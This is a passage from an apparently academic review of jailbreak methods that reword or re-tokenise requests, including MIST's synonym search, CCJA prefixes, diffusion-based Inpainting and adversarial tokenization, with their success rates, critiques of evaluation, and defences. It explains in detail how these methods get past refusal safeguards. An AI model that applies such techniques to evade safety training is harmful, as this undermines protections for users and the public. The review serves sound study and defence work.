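Results for other attacks cannot settle this, because jailbreaks work in different ways. *HARC* (2026) reports that a role-play attack called DAN suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal intact, while PAIR lowered the harmfulness signal and activated refusal. CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task, suppressed both. With DAN and PAIR, both signals became strong again once the model was writing its reply, but this was too late to stop the reply.

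LatentBreak may need to change the model's internal state only slightly. In two-dimensional plots for Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B, successful prompts from GCG and two other attacks formed tight clusters nearer the harmless prompts, whereas those from LatentBreak had barely moved. Mura and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, and a two-dimensional plot can hide movement in other dimensions. Still, some of their samples suggest that refusal can depend on small details of wording. One changes only the opening verb, and another, for GPT-OSS-20B, changes two verbs, one of them to a verb that sounds more suspicious than the original.

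### Local edits after a full rewrite

AGILE, the method of Wang and colleagues, uses the target's internal state in a different way. Instead of measuring distance from an average, it trains a small classifier to predict from the representation of the last token whether the model will refuse. The classifier is right about 90% of the time. For each of the few words that receive the most attention, AGILE picks the synonym that minimises

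$$\mathcal{L} = \log\big(1 + \exp(z_{\mathrm{ref}} - z_{\mathrm{acc}})\big)$$

Here $z_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $z_{\mathrm{acc}}$ are the classifier's scores for refusal and acceptance. If they are 3 and 1, the loss is 2.13. A synonym that changes them to 2.5 and 1.5 lowers the loss to 1.31. This loss measures refusal more directly than LatentBreak's distance, which also reflects topic and style. AGILE then inserts tokens where attention is low, using a second classifier that separates harmful from harmless prompts.

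When Wang and colleagues tested the stages separately, the full rewrite gave most of the gain, and the later synonyms and insertions added less. Choosing the positions by attention instead of at random raised success by 0 to 6.5 percentage points across six models. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences could be chance.

This is consistent with the large gains from word changes in LatentBreak. A rewrite may already have removed most of the wording that triggers refusal, leaving less for later edits to remove.

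AGILE's success rates, which range from 68.5% to 89.0%, depend on repeated attempts. AGILE makes 25 versions of each request and counts the request as a success if any version receives the highest harm score. On Llama-3-8B, 76.0% of requests succeeded by this measure, but the averages Wang and colleagues report for different kinds of wording imply that only about 13.5% of the individual prompts succeeded.

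Five or seven edits usually worked best, and nine did worse. In one example with nine edits, the request's meaning had changed so much that the model wrote an imaginative story with little practical information.

Wang and colleagues also ran PiF for comparison, and it did much worse than in its original paper. On Llama-3.1-8B, only 5.5% of requests received a reply with the highest harm score, and the mean score was 1.37 out of 5, compared with 4.30 in the original paper. The two papers used different requests and judges, but the gap in mean scores is large enough to cast further doubt on PiF's original results.

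### How few internal changes restore refusal

The studies above change the words and observe what happens inside the model. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) instead started with a successful jailbreak and looked for the smallest set of internal changes that would make the model refuse it.

The LOCA method starts with a refused request and a jailbreak version of it that succeeds. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a representation into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. LOCA estimates which feature, at which token, would do most to restore the refusal if set to its strength in the original request. It makes that change, recalculates the estimates and repeats.

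Restoring refusal took about six changes on average on Llama-3.1-8B and about nine on Gemma-3-27B, where the changes were in layers from the 36th onwards. Two earlier methods, which average their estimates over all tokens, usually failed even after 20 changes. Recalculating after each change also mattered, which suggests that the effects of the changes depend on one another.

In early layers, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's request, but by the middle layers it relied more on the chat template and punctuation. This shift fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the refusal signal appears at the end of the template. It also suggests why replacing a few words can be effective, since those words may influence early processing that affects whether the model later refuses. Kumar and Ahuja did not test this on LatentBreak, and their results come from 35 other jailbreak methods.

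LOCA's main measure of refusal is also limited because it checks whether the reply's first token matches that of the original refusal, and a reply that starts that way may still comply. The number of changed features is more certain than their meaning. In one case, the model refused after the last change strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, so Kumar and Ahuja concluded that they had probably misinterpreted the feature.

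## Synonym search using only the model's replies (MIST)

PiF needs a source model to choose its words, and LatentBreak reads the target's internal values. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MIST*, introduced a method that needs neither. It replaces words in a refused request with synonyms and relies on the target's replies to show which versions get past refusal. MIST changes only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and it takes the synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of English. Its aim is to find the version closest to the original request $x$ that the target does not refuse:

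$$\max_{\hat{x}} \; \mathrm{Sim}(x, \hat{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Judge}(M(\hat{x})) = 1$$

Here $M(\hat{x})$ is the target's reply to the edited request $\hat{x}$, and the judge returns 1 if the reply contains no refusal phrase. $\mathrm{Sim}$ compares the sentence embeddings of the original and edited requests. Unlike the attacks on classifiers, MIST sets no minimum similarity, so if the target answers only versions that have lost the original intent, the search returns the most similar of those.

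### The cost of trying every synonym

A request with $m$ replaceable words and $c$ options for each, including the original word, has $c^m$ versions. According to Zheng and colleagues, WordNet lists two or three synonyms for most words, so $c$ is usually 3 or 4. A request with ten replaceable words has 59,049 versions if $c = 3$ and 1,048,576 if $c = 4$. Testing each version takes one query to the target model.

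A simpler form of MIST, the sequential search, tries every option for the first word, then every combination for the first two words, and so on. With three options per word, the first four words take 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 queries, and adding the fifth would take another 243. Zheng and colleagues allowed 200 queries, so the search may use up its queries before it reaches the word that triggers the refusal.

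The full method starts with random combinations instead. Suppose the target would answer a share $\alpha$ of all versions. The first attempt costs one query, and with probability $1-\alpha$ it fails and the search is back where it started. The expected number of queries $E$ therefore satisfies

$$E = 1 + (1-\alpha)E, \quad \text{so} \quad E = \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

If 5% of versions work, the search needs 20 queries on average, whether there are a thousand versions or a million. If 1% work, it needs 100 on average and has a 37% chance of finding nothing within the full method's limit of 100 queries. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the formula with values of $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.7 but do not report the actual value for any model.

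### Substitute, restore, improve

The first version that the target answers may differ greatly from the original prompt, because the random stage can change every replaceable word. MIST then restores the original words one at a time, keeping each one that does not trigger a refusal. It next tries other synonyms for the remaining replacements, starting with the one least similar to its original word, and keeps the version most similar to the original prompt that the target still answers.

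Suppose the toy model refuses "Describe how to bake a large cake". The search might run as follows:

| Stage | Version sent to the model | Reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Explain how to bake a big cake | refusal | try again |
| Substitute | Explain how to heat a big bar | answer | go to the next stage |
| Restore | Describe how to heat a big bar | answer | "describe" is back |
| Restore | Describe how to bake a big bar | refusal | "heat" stays |
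| Restore | Describe how to heat a large bar | answer | "large" is back |
| Restore | Describe how to heat a large cake | answer | "cake" is back |
| Improve | Describe how to cook a large cake | answer | "cook" replaces "heat" |

The final version still asks for roughly the same instructions as the original. If the model had refused the version with "cook", MIST would have returned "Describe how to heat a large cake". This prompt differs from the original by one word, but it asks how to warm up a finished cake.

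### Success rates and query counts

The main test used JailbreakBench, a set of 100 requests covering ten kinds of misuse. In each pair of success rates below, the first is based on the refusal-phrase list and the second on GPT-4o's judgment of whether the reply gave practical help with something harmful. AutoDAN evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm, and TAP extends PAIR by exploring several branches and dropping the weak ones.

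| Attack | GPT-4o | Queries | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Queries | Llama-3-8B | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 6% / 2% | – | 2% / 2% | – | 39% / 31% | 256,000 |
| AutoDAN | 19% / 18% | – | 11% / 1% | – | 30% / 29% | 25.4 |
| PAIR | 20% / 19% | 32.1 | 12% / 7% | 59.9 | 9% / 9% | 77.5 |
| TAP | 43% / 34% | 30.8 | 16% / 12% | 96.7 | 13% / 13% | 62.9 |
| Simple Adaptive Attack | 86% / 84% | 1,000 | 75% / 75% | – | 81% / 80% | 1,000 |
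| MIST, sequential | 86% / 71% | 113.2 | 63% / 50% | 179.7 | 62% / 45% | 166.4 |
| MIST, full | 91% / 86% | 27.6 | 74% / 70% | 44.5 | 88% / 85% | 47.1 |

GCG and AutoDAN need white-box access, so they were tested on GPT-4o and Claude using prompts built on Llama-3-8B. For Claude, the Simple Adaptive Attack supplied the start of the model's reply instead of searching for a suffix.

MIST and the Simple Adaptive Attack are about equally successful, but MIST needs far fewer queries. Under the GPT-4o judge, their success rates differ by at most five percentage points on each of the six models tested, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 100 requests.

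The query counts make MIST look somewhat more efficient than it is because they average only successful attacks. If each of the 26 failures on Claude used the full 100 queries, the average over all requests would be about 59 instead of 44.5. GCG's figure of 256,000 is its entire search budget (1,000 steps of 256 test runs each), so it is not comparable with the others.

Some of the other attacks may also have performed worse here than they can. PAIR scored 38.3% on GPT-4 Turbo when Zheng and colleagues ran it on AdvBench, whereas Lin and colleagues got 85.6% with it on GPT-4, using the same requests and a similar refusal-phrase rule. The MIST paper also doesn't report how often the unaltered request would succeed in 100 attempts, so, as with PiF, some of MIST's successes may come from repetition alone.

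The models in these tests are now old, but changing the words of a request still works on some newer ones. *ICO* (2026), which replaces harmful terms and repeatedly revises the context around them, reports success on 69% to 99% of AdvBench requests across five models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4.

MIST's prompts transferred unevenly between models. Of those that worked on GPT-4 Turbo, 60% also worked on Qwen-3-8B and 49% on GPT-4o, but only 12% worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although MIST succeeded on 70% of requests when it attacked Claude directly. A likely reason is that the search restores as many original words as it can while the prompt still works on the target model, so another model may well refuse the resulting prompt.

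### Does the original intent survive?

Restoring the original words greatly improves the quality of the replies. When Zheng and colleagues skipped restoration, the success rate on Llama-3-8B was 79% when measured by checking for refusal phrases, but only 43% when judged by GPT-4o. With restoration, the figures were 88% and 85%. The gap between the two measures also narrowed on the other five models, which the researchers attribute to fewer off-topic replies.

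The same comparison gives an idea of how noisy the results are. Restoration starts only after the target has stopped refusing, so leaving it out should not lower the refusal-phrase success rate, but the rate fell by 4 to 12 points. The target's replies vary from one query to the next, which may explain some of the drop.

Even the stricter judge, like PiF's, is given only the reply, so it cannot confirm that the original intent of the request survived. The search itself uses a cruder check, which looks for 13 words and phrases, including "illegal" and "unethical". If the target complies but warns that something is illegal, the search counts the reply as a refusal and continues. It counts "I won't write that" as an answer, although *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a classification of refusals, includes that sentence among its typical examples, along with refusals that contain no marker phrase.

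This leaves the similarity score as the main safeguard for intent. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a deployed program that used sentence embeddings to check whether a rewritten instruction kept its meaning. The program caught none of 56 changes that broke the meaning, including one that turned an instruction to withhold a study drug into an instruction to administer it, with a similarity of 0.96 out of 1. Stricter thresholds barely helped, because faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99 and harmful changes scored between 0.83 and almost 1.

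As in the attacks on classifiers, a score that mostly reflects shared wording favours a one-word change that reverses the meaning over a paraphrase that keeps it. This is less of a problem for MIST than for the program that Frias audited, because MIST compares versions that all share most of their words with the original. When Frias held the amount of shared wording constant, the two best embedding models ranked a paraphrase above a reversal in 79% to 90% of comparisons. These tests used only ten pairs of each kind, and MIST's embedding model may do better or worse.

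An alternative is an entailment test, in which a model checks whether each text follows from the other. *D-Judge* (2026) compared both checks with human judgements of 100 rewritten replies, and the entailment test agreed with people more often than a similarity threshold of 0.8. However, Frias found that an entailment model performed well on one set of instructions but close to chance on another, separately written set. Neither check can replace human raters, and Zheng and colleagues report no human ratings of their prompts.

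WordNet does at least protect MIST from the antonyms that masked language models suggest, because it records antonyms and broader terms separately from synonyms. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) used those other relations to produce sentences that look alike but differ in meaning. MIST can still choose a synonym for the wrong sense of a word, because it has no step that works out which sense the request uses. For example, "bar" can replace "cake" when the cake is made of soap.

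### How much of a refusal depends on a few words

MIST picks words at random because it has no information about which ones matter. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* that most such edits are wasted, because a few tokens account for most of a refusal. To design an attack called TriageFuzz, they used attention in an open-weight model to estimate how much each token contributes. The estimates were very uneven, much like the perceived importance that Lin and colleagues measured in Llama 2.

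Attention is an indirect measure, since a model can attend to a token without that token causing the refusal. Stronger evidence is that edits aimed at the high-scoring tokens succeeded sooner than edits at random positions on all three models tested.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested how single words affect refusals in eight open-weight models. They took harmless requests that the models wrongly refused and replaced one word with a synonym, choosing the word for its estimated effect on refusal. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that had little estimated effect changed the rate by at most 2 points.

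In a further test on harmless requests, replacing the critical word with any suitable synonym lowered refusals by 4 to 24 points, and choosing the best available synonym lowered them by only another 2 to 8. Picking the right word to replace therefore matters more than finding the best synonym for it, which helps explain how MIST can succeed with random synonyms from a short list.

Harmful requests were harder to reword. For a quarter of them, no synonym kept the meaning without also suggesting harm. Where a replacement was possible, it lowered the refusal rate by 0.08 to 0.23 but raised a classifier's harmfulness score for the replies by at most 0.04. Many of the replies that were no longer refusals must therefore have contained little harmful content.

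Words unrelated to the request can also affect whether a model refuses. Zhang and colleagues added an unrelated harmful word to the end of prompts that all eight models had answered, and refusals rose by 10 to 49 points.

Vocabulary is only one influence on whether a model refuses. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) compared harmful and harmless requests with and without trigger words, and estimated that harmful content multiplied the odds of refusal by about 170, while a trigger word multiplied them by about 9.

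### Do models refuse the same prompts?

Chen and colleagues also found that models largely agree on which prompts deserve refusal. For each model, they trained a simple classifier on its internal values to score how strongly a prompt leans towards refusal. For most pairs of models, the rank correlation between the scores was close to 0.9, where 1 means both models put the prompts in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

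This figure is less impressive than it looks, because the prompts were a mix of plainly harmful and harmless ones. Suppose half were harmful, and two models ranked all of those above the harmless ones but ordered the prompts randomly within each half. Their rank correlation would already be 0.75. To reach 0.9, they would need a correlation of only about 0.6 within each half. The classifiers had also learned from the same labels, which probably brought their scores closer together.

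The scores are internal estimates, not observed refusals. Two models could rank every prompt identically but have different thresholds for refusing, so that one refuses three times as many. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in requests where helpfulness conflicts with safety. All the models refused more on certain sensitive topics, but OpenAI's o3 refused directly much more often than the others. Different thresholds would also explain why so few MIST prompts transferred from GPT-4 Turbo to Claude.

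Agreement between models is weaker for individual words. Zhang and colleagues ranked tens of thousands of words by their effect on each model's internal refusal signal, and the correlations between models ranged from 0.29 to 0.81. Still, 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight models.

### Consequences for defenders

Keeping a model's weights secret offers limited protection because models share some of these sensitivities. An attacker can study an open-weight model to learn which parts of a request are likely to trigger refusal in other models. Developers can do the same to find weaknesses before release.

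Safety tests should also vary their wording. Zhang and colleagues point out that a benchmark's refusal rate depends on the wording of its requests, so a model may score well because it has learned to refuse those particular words. Testing several synonymous versions of each request would show how much of the score depends on vocabulary.

Training can weaken the link between wording and refusal. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed the harmful parts of requests used in safety training and kept the harmless remainder. A Llama 3 model trained on the original requests refused 71% of the remainders, even though its training also included ordinary harmless requests. It refused 45% of more loosely worded versions.

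Xue and colleagues then used such remainders, paired with helpful answers, as the harmless part of the training data. Replacing about 22,000 general examples with 248 of these reduced refusals of ordinary maths problems from 96% to 1%. Safety declined modestly, as success rates on three sets of harmful requests rose from at most 1.4% to between 2% and 8%. To catch reworded attacks as well, developers would probably have to add harmful requests that avoid the usual trigger words.

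Rewriting each prompt before it reaches the model is a less promising defence, because a faithful rewrite keeps the harmful intent. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, a defence of this type raised the success rate of attacks that rely on meaning, from 13.3% to 16.0%.

MIST's successful attacks took 23 to 47 queries on average, many of them nearly identical and some of them refused. A provider could detect this pattern by monitoring each account's queries, but a filter that examines one prompt at a time would miss it.

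## Filling in longer stretches of a prompt (CCJA and Inpainting)

The word-substitution methods change a request one word or token at a time. Two methods from 2025 use infilling models to produce longer passages. CCJA leaves the request unchanged and modifies a passage in front of it, using the output layer of BERT. Inpainting starts from the reply the attacker wants and uses a diffusion language model to fill in the whole prompt.

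### Changing a whole passage at once

*CCJA* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Context-Coherent Jailbreak Attack, which needs white-box access. The target model writes a passage that encourages a model to carry out the next instruction. CCJA puts this prefix before the unaltered request and adjusts the prefix until the target complies. Like GCG, it is meant to make the target more likely to begin its reply agreeably.

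BERT converts the prefix into a list of numbers for each position, the hidden states $\mathbf{h}$, and CCJA adds a small shift $\delta$ to them. Since these numbers can change by any amount, CCJA can use gradients to improve the shift at every position at once. GCG has to test one token swap after another because there are no intermediate values between tokens.

BERT's output layer then turns the shifted numbers back into words. Because BERT's training taught this layer to pick words that fit their surroundings, a slightly shifted state should decode to the original token or to another that suits the context. CCJA minimises

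$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_j + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_d$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_j$ is low when the agreeable opening is probable, and $\mathcal{L}_d$ is low when the output layer would still reproduce the original prefix. Zhou and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, so $\mathcal{L}_j$ has nine times the weight of $\mathcal{L}_d$.

### What decoding can lose

The output layer decodes each position separately, from hidden states that BERT computed for the original prefix, so a new word at one position does not affect the words chosen elsewhere. For example, if a prefix contains "follow each step carefully and exactly", a shift at "carefully" might make "exactly" the best-scoring word there, which gives "exactly and exactly". Sample prompts in the paper contain similar errors, such as "and and" and a list in which all three adjectives are "appropriate".

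The shift can also lose its effect when the search ends. During the search, the target receives a weighted blend of tokens, because choosing a single token would block the gradient. The finished prompt must consist of single tokens, which may work less well than the blend. Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries*, tried the same blending technique in a different attack and found the gradients too weak to change the selected tokens.

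BERT and the target model also have different vocabularies. CCJA maps between them, but the paper does not explain how it handles words that the two tokenisers split differently.

### CCJA's success rates and fluency

Zhou and colleagues tested CCJA on AdvBench with seven open-weight models. They judged the responses by checking for refusal phrases and by running Llama Guard 3, a classifier that screens text for harmful content. The table gives the Llama Guard 3 results for four of the models and the perplexity of the prompts, measured with GPT-2.

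| Target model | Success: GCG | AutoDAN | CCJA | Perplexity: GCG | AutoDAN | CCJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 65.2% | 56.4% | 61.7% | 423 | 139 | 86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 51.2% | 70.0% | 73.7% | 125 | 71 | 27 |
| Vicuna-7B | 81.3% | 86.0% | 86.9% | 224 | 89 | 51 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 83.2% | 86.8% | 82.8% | 387 | 87 | 55 |

CCJA had the highest success rate on four of the seven models and the lowest perplexity on all of them. Its success rate ranked third on Mistral-7B v0.2, although the paper claims it ranked first or second on every model. Llama Guard, the judge, received only the replies, as did the judges used for PiF and MIST.

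Some of the perplexity figures are doubtful. For four of the five attacks, the values for Vicuna-13B and Guanaco-13B are identical to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. The paper also reports that the search raised the perplexity of the prefixes for Llama 3 by 80 on average, which is hard to reconcile with a perplexity of 27 for the complete prompts, since they consist mostly of the prefix.

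On weakly defended models, the first draft of the prefix was usually enough to get past the refusal-phrase check. It succeeded for 84.0% of requests on Vicuna-7B, and the search raised this to 98.3%. The search helped far more on Llama-2-7B, where it raised the rate from 15.6% to 67.2%. But CCJA tries each new version of the prefix on the target until one succeeds, so repeated attempts probably explain part of these gains.

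### An earlier attack that rewrites the request

In *DiffusionAttacker*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) had already searched a continuous space, but they rewrote the request itself. Their generator is a text diffusion model, which starts from random numbers and removes noise in many steps until the numbers correspond to words. They trained it partly on paraphrases so that it would restate a sentence without changing its meaning.

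DiffusionAttacker uses gradients to guide its generator as it rewrites a harmful request. The gradients steer it towards text that stays similar to the original but leads a small classifier to rate the target model's internal state as that of a harmless prompt. The attack therefore needs white-box access, as LatentBreak does.

The similarity measure compares the average of the token embeddings in each text. Averaging ignores word order, so "a sugar-free cake with flour" and "a flour-free cake with sugar" would count as identical. This makes the measure a weak safeguard for a method that can change every word and its position.

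Wang and colleagues tested DiffusionAttacker on 900 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. GPT-4o judged that it succeeded on 74% of them with Llama-3-8B and on 71% to 79% with three other models. Of the five other attacks, GCG did best on Llama-3-8B, with 54%. GPT-4o also checked whether each reply was consistent with the prompt, but the paper does not specify whether GPT-4o was given the original prompt or the rewritten one. If it was given only the rewritten one, it could not detect whether the rewriting had changed the intent of the request.

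The diffusion model contributed more to fluency than to attack success. When Wang and colleagues removed it and optimised random vectors directly, the success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 74% to 60%, while average perplexity rose from 35 to 299.

These perplexities are not comparable with CCJA's. On Llama-3-8B, GCG's average is 1,720 in the DiffusionAttacker paper and 125 in the CCJA paper. One reason is that Wang and colleagues calculated perplexity with the target model instead of GPT-2.

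Neither method works directly on a closed model, so both papers combined the method's output with existing black-box attacks. CCJA's prefixes raised PAIR's success rate on GPT-4o from 35% to 49%, and DiffusionAttacker's rewrites raised it from 39% to 44%. Neither paper reports whether an ordinary prefix or paraphrase would have helped as much.

### From a reply back to a prompt

*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (Lüdke et al., 2025) introduced Inpainting, which shares its name with the technique of filling in missing parts of an image. It uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model that works on tokens instead of continuous vectors. Like BERT, LLaDA learns to predict hidden tokens, but its training can hide any share of the text, up to all of it.

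To generate text, the model starts with every position hidden. It predicts all of them, keeps its most confident predictions, and repeats with those tokens in place. The model can base later predictions on earlier ones, so it can fill a gap of dozens of tokens with fewer of the mismatches that arise when BERT fills neighbouring blanks independently.

If $x$ is a prompt and $y$ a reply, a chat model gives $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of the reply given the prompt. A diffusion model trained on whole texts, including questions with their answers, learns the joint probability $p(x, y)$, which measures how likely the two are to occur together. For a desired reply $y^\star$, Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each prompt:

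$$p(x \mid y^\star) = \frac{p(x, y^\star)}{p(y^\star)}$$

Suppose $y^\star$ is a recipe for sponge cake, and only four prompts exist. All the numbers are invented.

| Prompt | Probability of the prompt | Probability of the recipe given the prompt | Joint probability | Probability of the prompt given the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I bake a cake? | 0.020 | 0.30 | 0.006 | 60% |
| What can I make with butter, sugar and eggs? | 0.015 | 0.20 | 0.003 | 30% |
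| Write the baking page of a school magazine | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 10% |
| How do I knit a scarf? | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The joint probabilities add up to 0.010, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. Inpainting sets the recipe as the reply and has the diffusion model fill in the hidden prompt, without calculating such a table. Prompts that often accompany such a recipe should therefore come up most often.

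### Why sampling can replace search

Suppose the toy model refuses "How do I bake a cake?" but answers the other two baking prompts. Those two have a combined probability of 40%, so three samples include at least one working prompt with probability $1 - 0.6^3$, or 78%. Success therefore depends on the number of samples and on $\alpha$, the share of samples that work.

GCG improves one suffix through many thousands of tests on a source model. Inpainting instead generates its prompts independently and without querying the target, so the same prompts can be used against any number of targets.

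The approach works only if $\alpha$ is not too small. Lüdke and colleagues argue that it should be large enough, because language models learn from overlapping text and so largely agree on which prompts lead to which replies. They prove that $\alpha$ is at least $q - \varepsilon$, where $q$ is the share of working prompts in an ideal shared distribution, with an allowance for how far the target departs from it, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest possible error of the diffusion model. If $q$ is 2% and $\varepsilon$ is 5%, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing about $\alpha$.

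In their survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) object that developers often filter harmful text out of training data, so the diffusion model's estimates may be unreliable for the harmful replies the attack seeks. Safety training also deliberately makes the target model's output differ from ordinary text. Lüdke and colleagues answer that the attack needs only some overlap between the sampled prompts and those that still work. They are right, but the proof doesn't establish that this overlap exists, so experiments have to show it.

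The main experiments also depart from the theory, because their prompts are not true random samples from $p(x \mid y^\star)$. The model always chose its most probable token, and the variety came from hiding different random parts of the reply.

A comparison of three diffusion models gives some support to the idea that models that are better at modeling ordinary text produce more effective attacks. Against the hardest target, attacks succeeded 5% of the time with Dream, 80% with LLaDA-8B and 88% with the version of LLaDA used in the main tests, which had the most training data. But Dream began as a left-to-right model, which may explain most of its disadvantage. Diffusion models with instruction training also did poorly, and Lüdke and colleagues suggest that developers could limit misuse by releasing only the instruction-trained versions.

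### Results on ordinary and hardened models

The main test used the 100 requests in JailbreakBench and the desired reply supplied for each. The StrongREJECT classifier scored replies for harm from 0 to 1, and a request counted as a success if any reply scored above 0.5. LAT, Circuit Breakers and MixAT are versions of Llama-3-8B with extra training against attacks. Best-of-N makes random changes to spelling and capitalisation.

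| Attack | Attempts per request | Llama-3-8B | LAT | Circuit Breakers | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | – | 70% | 20% | 8% | 1% |
| PAIR | 20 | 25% | 14% | 7% | 1% |
| Best-of-N | 2,000 | 100% | 6% | 77% | 2% |
| Paraphrases by Llama 3 | 2,000 | – | 34% | 28% | 12% |
| Paraphrases by an uncensored Llama 3 | 2,000 | – | 59% | 41% | 20% |
| Inpainting | 2,000 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 88% |

Inpainting's 100% on the ordinary Llama-3-8B is not very informative, since random typing errors did equally well. Both attacks also reached 100% on Phi-4-Mini and Qwen-2.5-7B. Their results differ much more on the hardened models.

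The paraphrases are the most useful comparison because ordinary rewording got the same number of attempts. Inpainting did far better, so repetition and fluent rewording cannot explain all of its success. However, the paraphrasing models were instructed to keep the original goal, whereas Inpainting could drift towards an easier one.

An attack can succeed on most requests even if few of its prompts work. If every request were equally difficult, an 88% success rate with 2,000 samples per request would mean that only about one prompt in 1,000 worked. The 88% result for MixAT also depends heavily on the judge. With the HarmBench classifier, it fell to 45%, while the rates for LAT and Circuit Breakers fell only to 82% and 91%.

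With 100 prompts per request, Inpainting succeeded on 53% of requests to GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting. Best-of-N reached 13% and GCG 4%. The prompts could therefore transfer to a leading model of 2025, but OpenAI has since released newer models, which may respond differently.

Lüdke and colleagues report perplexity only in a graph. Their prompts' perplexity, measured with the target model, has a distribution that resembles those of ordinary user prompts and the original harmful requests.

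Developers can use the same technique for defence. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model to sample prompts that were more varied than GCG's, then trained models on them. Lüdke and colleagues report that this training substantially reduced Inpainting's success.

### A fixed reply instead of a fixed request

Word substitution keeps most of the original request and its word order, and CCJA keeps the whole request. Inpainting instead holds the desired reply fixed and uses a diffusion model to fill in the prompt. The model never receives the original request, so the prompt repeats the request's wording or order only where the reply happens to suggest them.

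Many different prompts can lead to the same reply. The school magazine prompt in the example does not ask for baking instructions, and a model could answer it with a page about the history of bread. The same can happen with harmful requests. One of the paper's three sample prompts asks only for an example of a general type of text, although the original request specified a topic and an argument.

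The main check on whether the original intent was kept is therefore the judge of the target's reply. As with DiffusionAttacker, it is unclear whether the judge was given the original request or the generated prompt. Lüdke and colleagues report no human ratings of whether the prompts or replies kept the original intent.

Dumitrescu and colleagues observed this drift when they built on Inpainting, and kept some fixed text around the gaps to prevent it. Long hidden stretches tended to turn into harmless questions that fitted the reply, or into text that read like part of the answer. But Lüdke and colleagues found that fixing the start of the prompt lowered success, partly because the diffusion model sometimes wrote a refusal straight after it.

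The number of attempts may explain the difference. An attacker who can try 2,000 prompts can succeed even if most of them fail. Dumitrescu and colleagues generated only 20 per request and sent the best five to the target. Without further guidance, their diffusion method succeeded on 6% of requests to Llama-3-8B, 23% to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 50% to Gemma-3-1B. They also used different requests and a different judge, so the number of samples alone does not explain the gap between 6% and Inpainting's 100% on Llama-3-8B.

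### Diffusion models as targets

Diffusion language models can also be the target of a jailbreak. Because they can fill gaps anywhere in a text, a user can supply a partly written reply for the model to complete. *The Devil behind the mask* (Wen, Qu and colleagues, 2025) showed that these models often complete such a reply even when the harmful request appears in full alongside it.

This differs from perturbing a prompt because the attacker manipulates the reply and can leave the request unchanged. The nearest equivalent with a GPT-type model is to supply the first few words of the reply, but a diffusion model also has to fit text that comes after a gap, which leaves little room for a refusal. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *MaskForge* that the harmful content can then come from the model's own infilling rather than from a continuation the attacker wrote.

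Wen and colleagues' attack succeeded on 60.5% of HarmBench requests against Dream-Instruct, the most resistant of the four diffusion models they tested. ReNeLLM succeeded on 6.5% and PAIR on 1.5%, and the model complied with none of the plain requests. The advantage was smaller on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, where their attack succeeded on 60.0% and PAIR on 43.6%.

*Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (Gan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares two attacks on four diffusion models, using the same requests. Sending AutoDAN prompts directly to the models succeeded on at most 12.5% of requests. For the second attack, the researchers used AutoDAN to obtain a harmful reply from Mistral-7B, hid at least four-fifths of its tokens and had the diffusion models restore them, which succeeded on 61% to 77% of requests. These rates overstate what the attacker gains, because Mistral had already supplied an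 answer.

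## Changing the tokens while the text stays readable

Inpainting replaces the whole prompt, but an attacker can also leave the text almost unchanged and alter only the tokens that the model receives. For a human reader, these attacks preserve wording, order and intent better than any word substitution, though the target model may interpret the request differently. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which invisible characters add tokens to the prompt while the text on screen looks identical.

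### One word, many splits

A tokeniser normally splits a given text in one standard way, but other token sequences from the same vocabulary can spell the same text. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of "penguin", which Llama 3's tokeniser splits into "p" and "enguin", although its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin".

A word of $n$ characters has $n-1$ places where a cut could fall, so it has at most $2^{n-1}$ splits. "Cat" has two such places and therefore four splits:

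cat · c|at · ca|t · c|a|t

All four splits are possible because the vocabulary contains every piece. Longer words have fewer splits than the maximum because the vocabulary lacks some of the pieces, but the maximum doubles with each added character. It is 2,048 for "tokenization" and about 563 trillion for a 50-character request.

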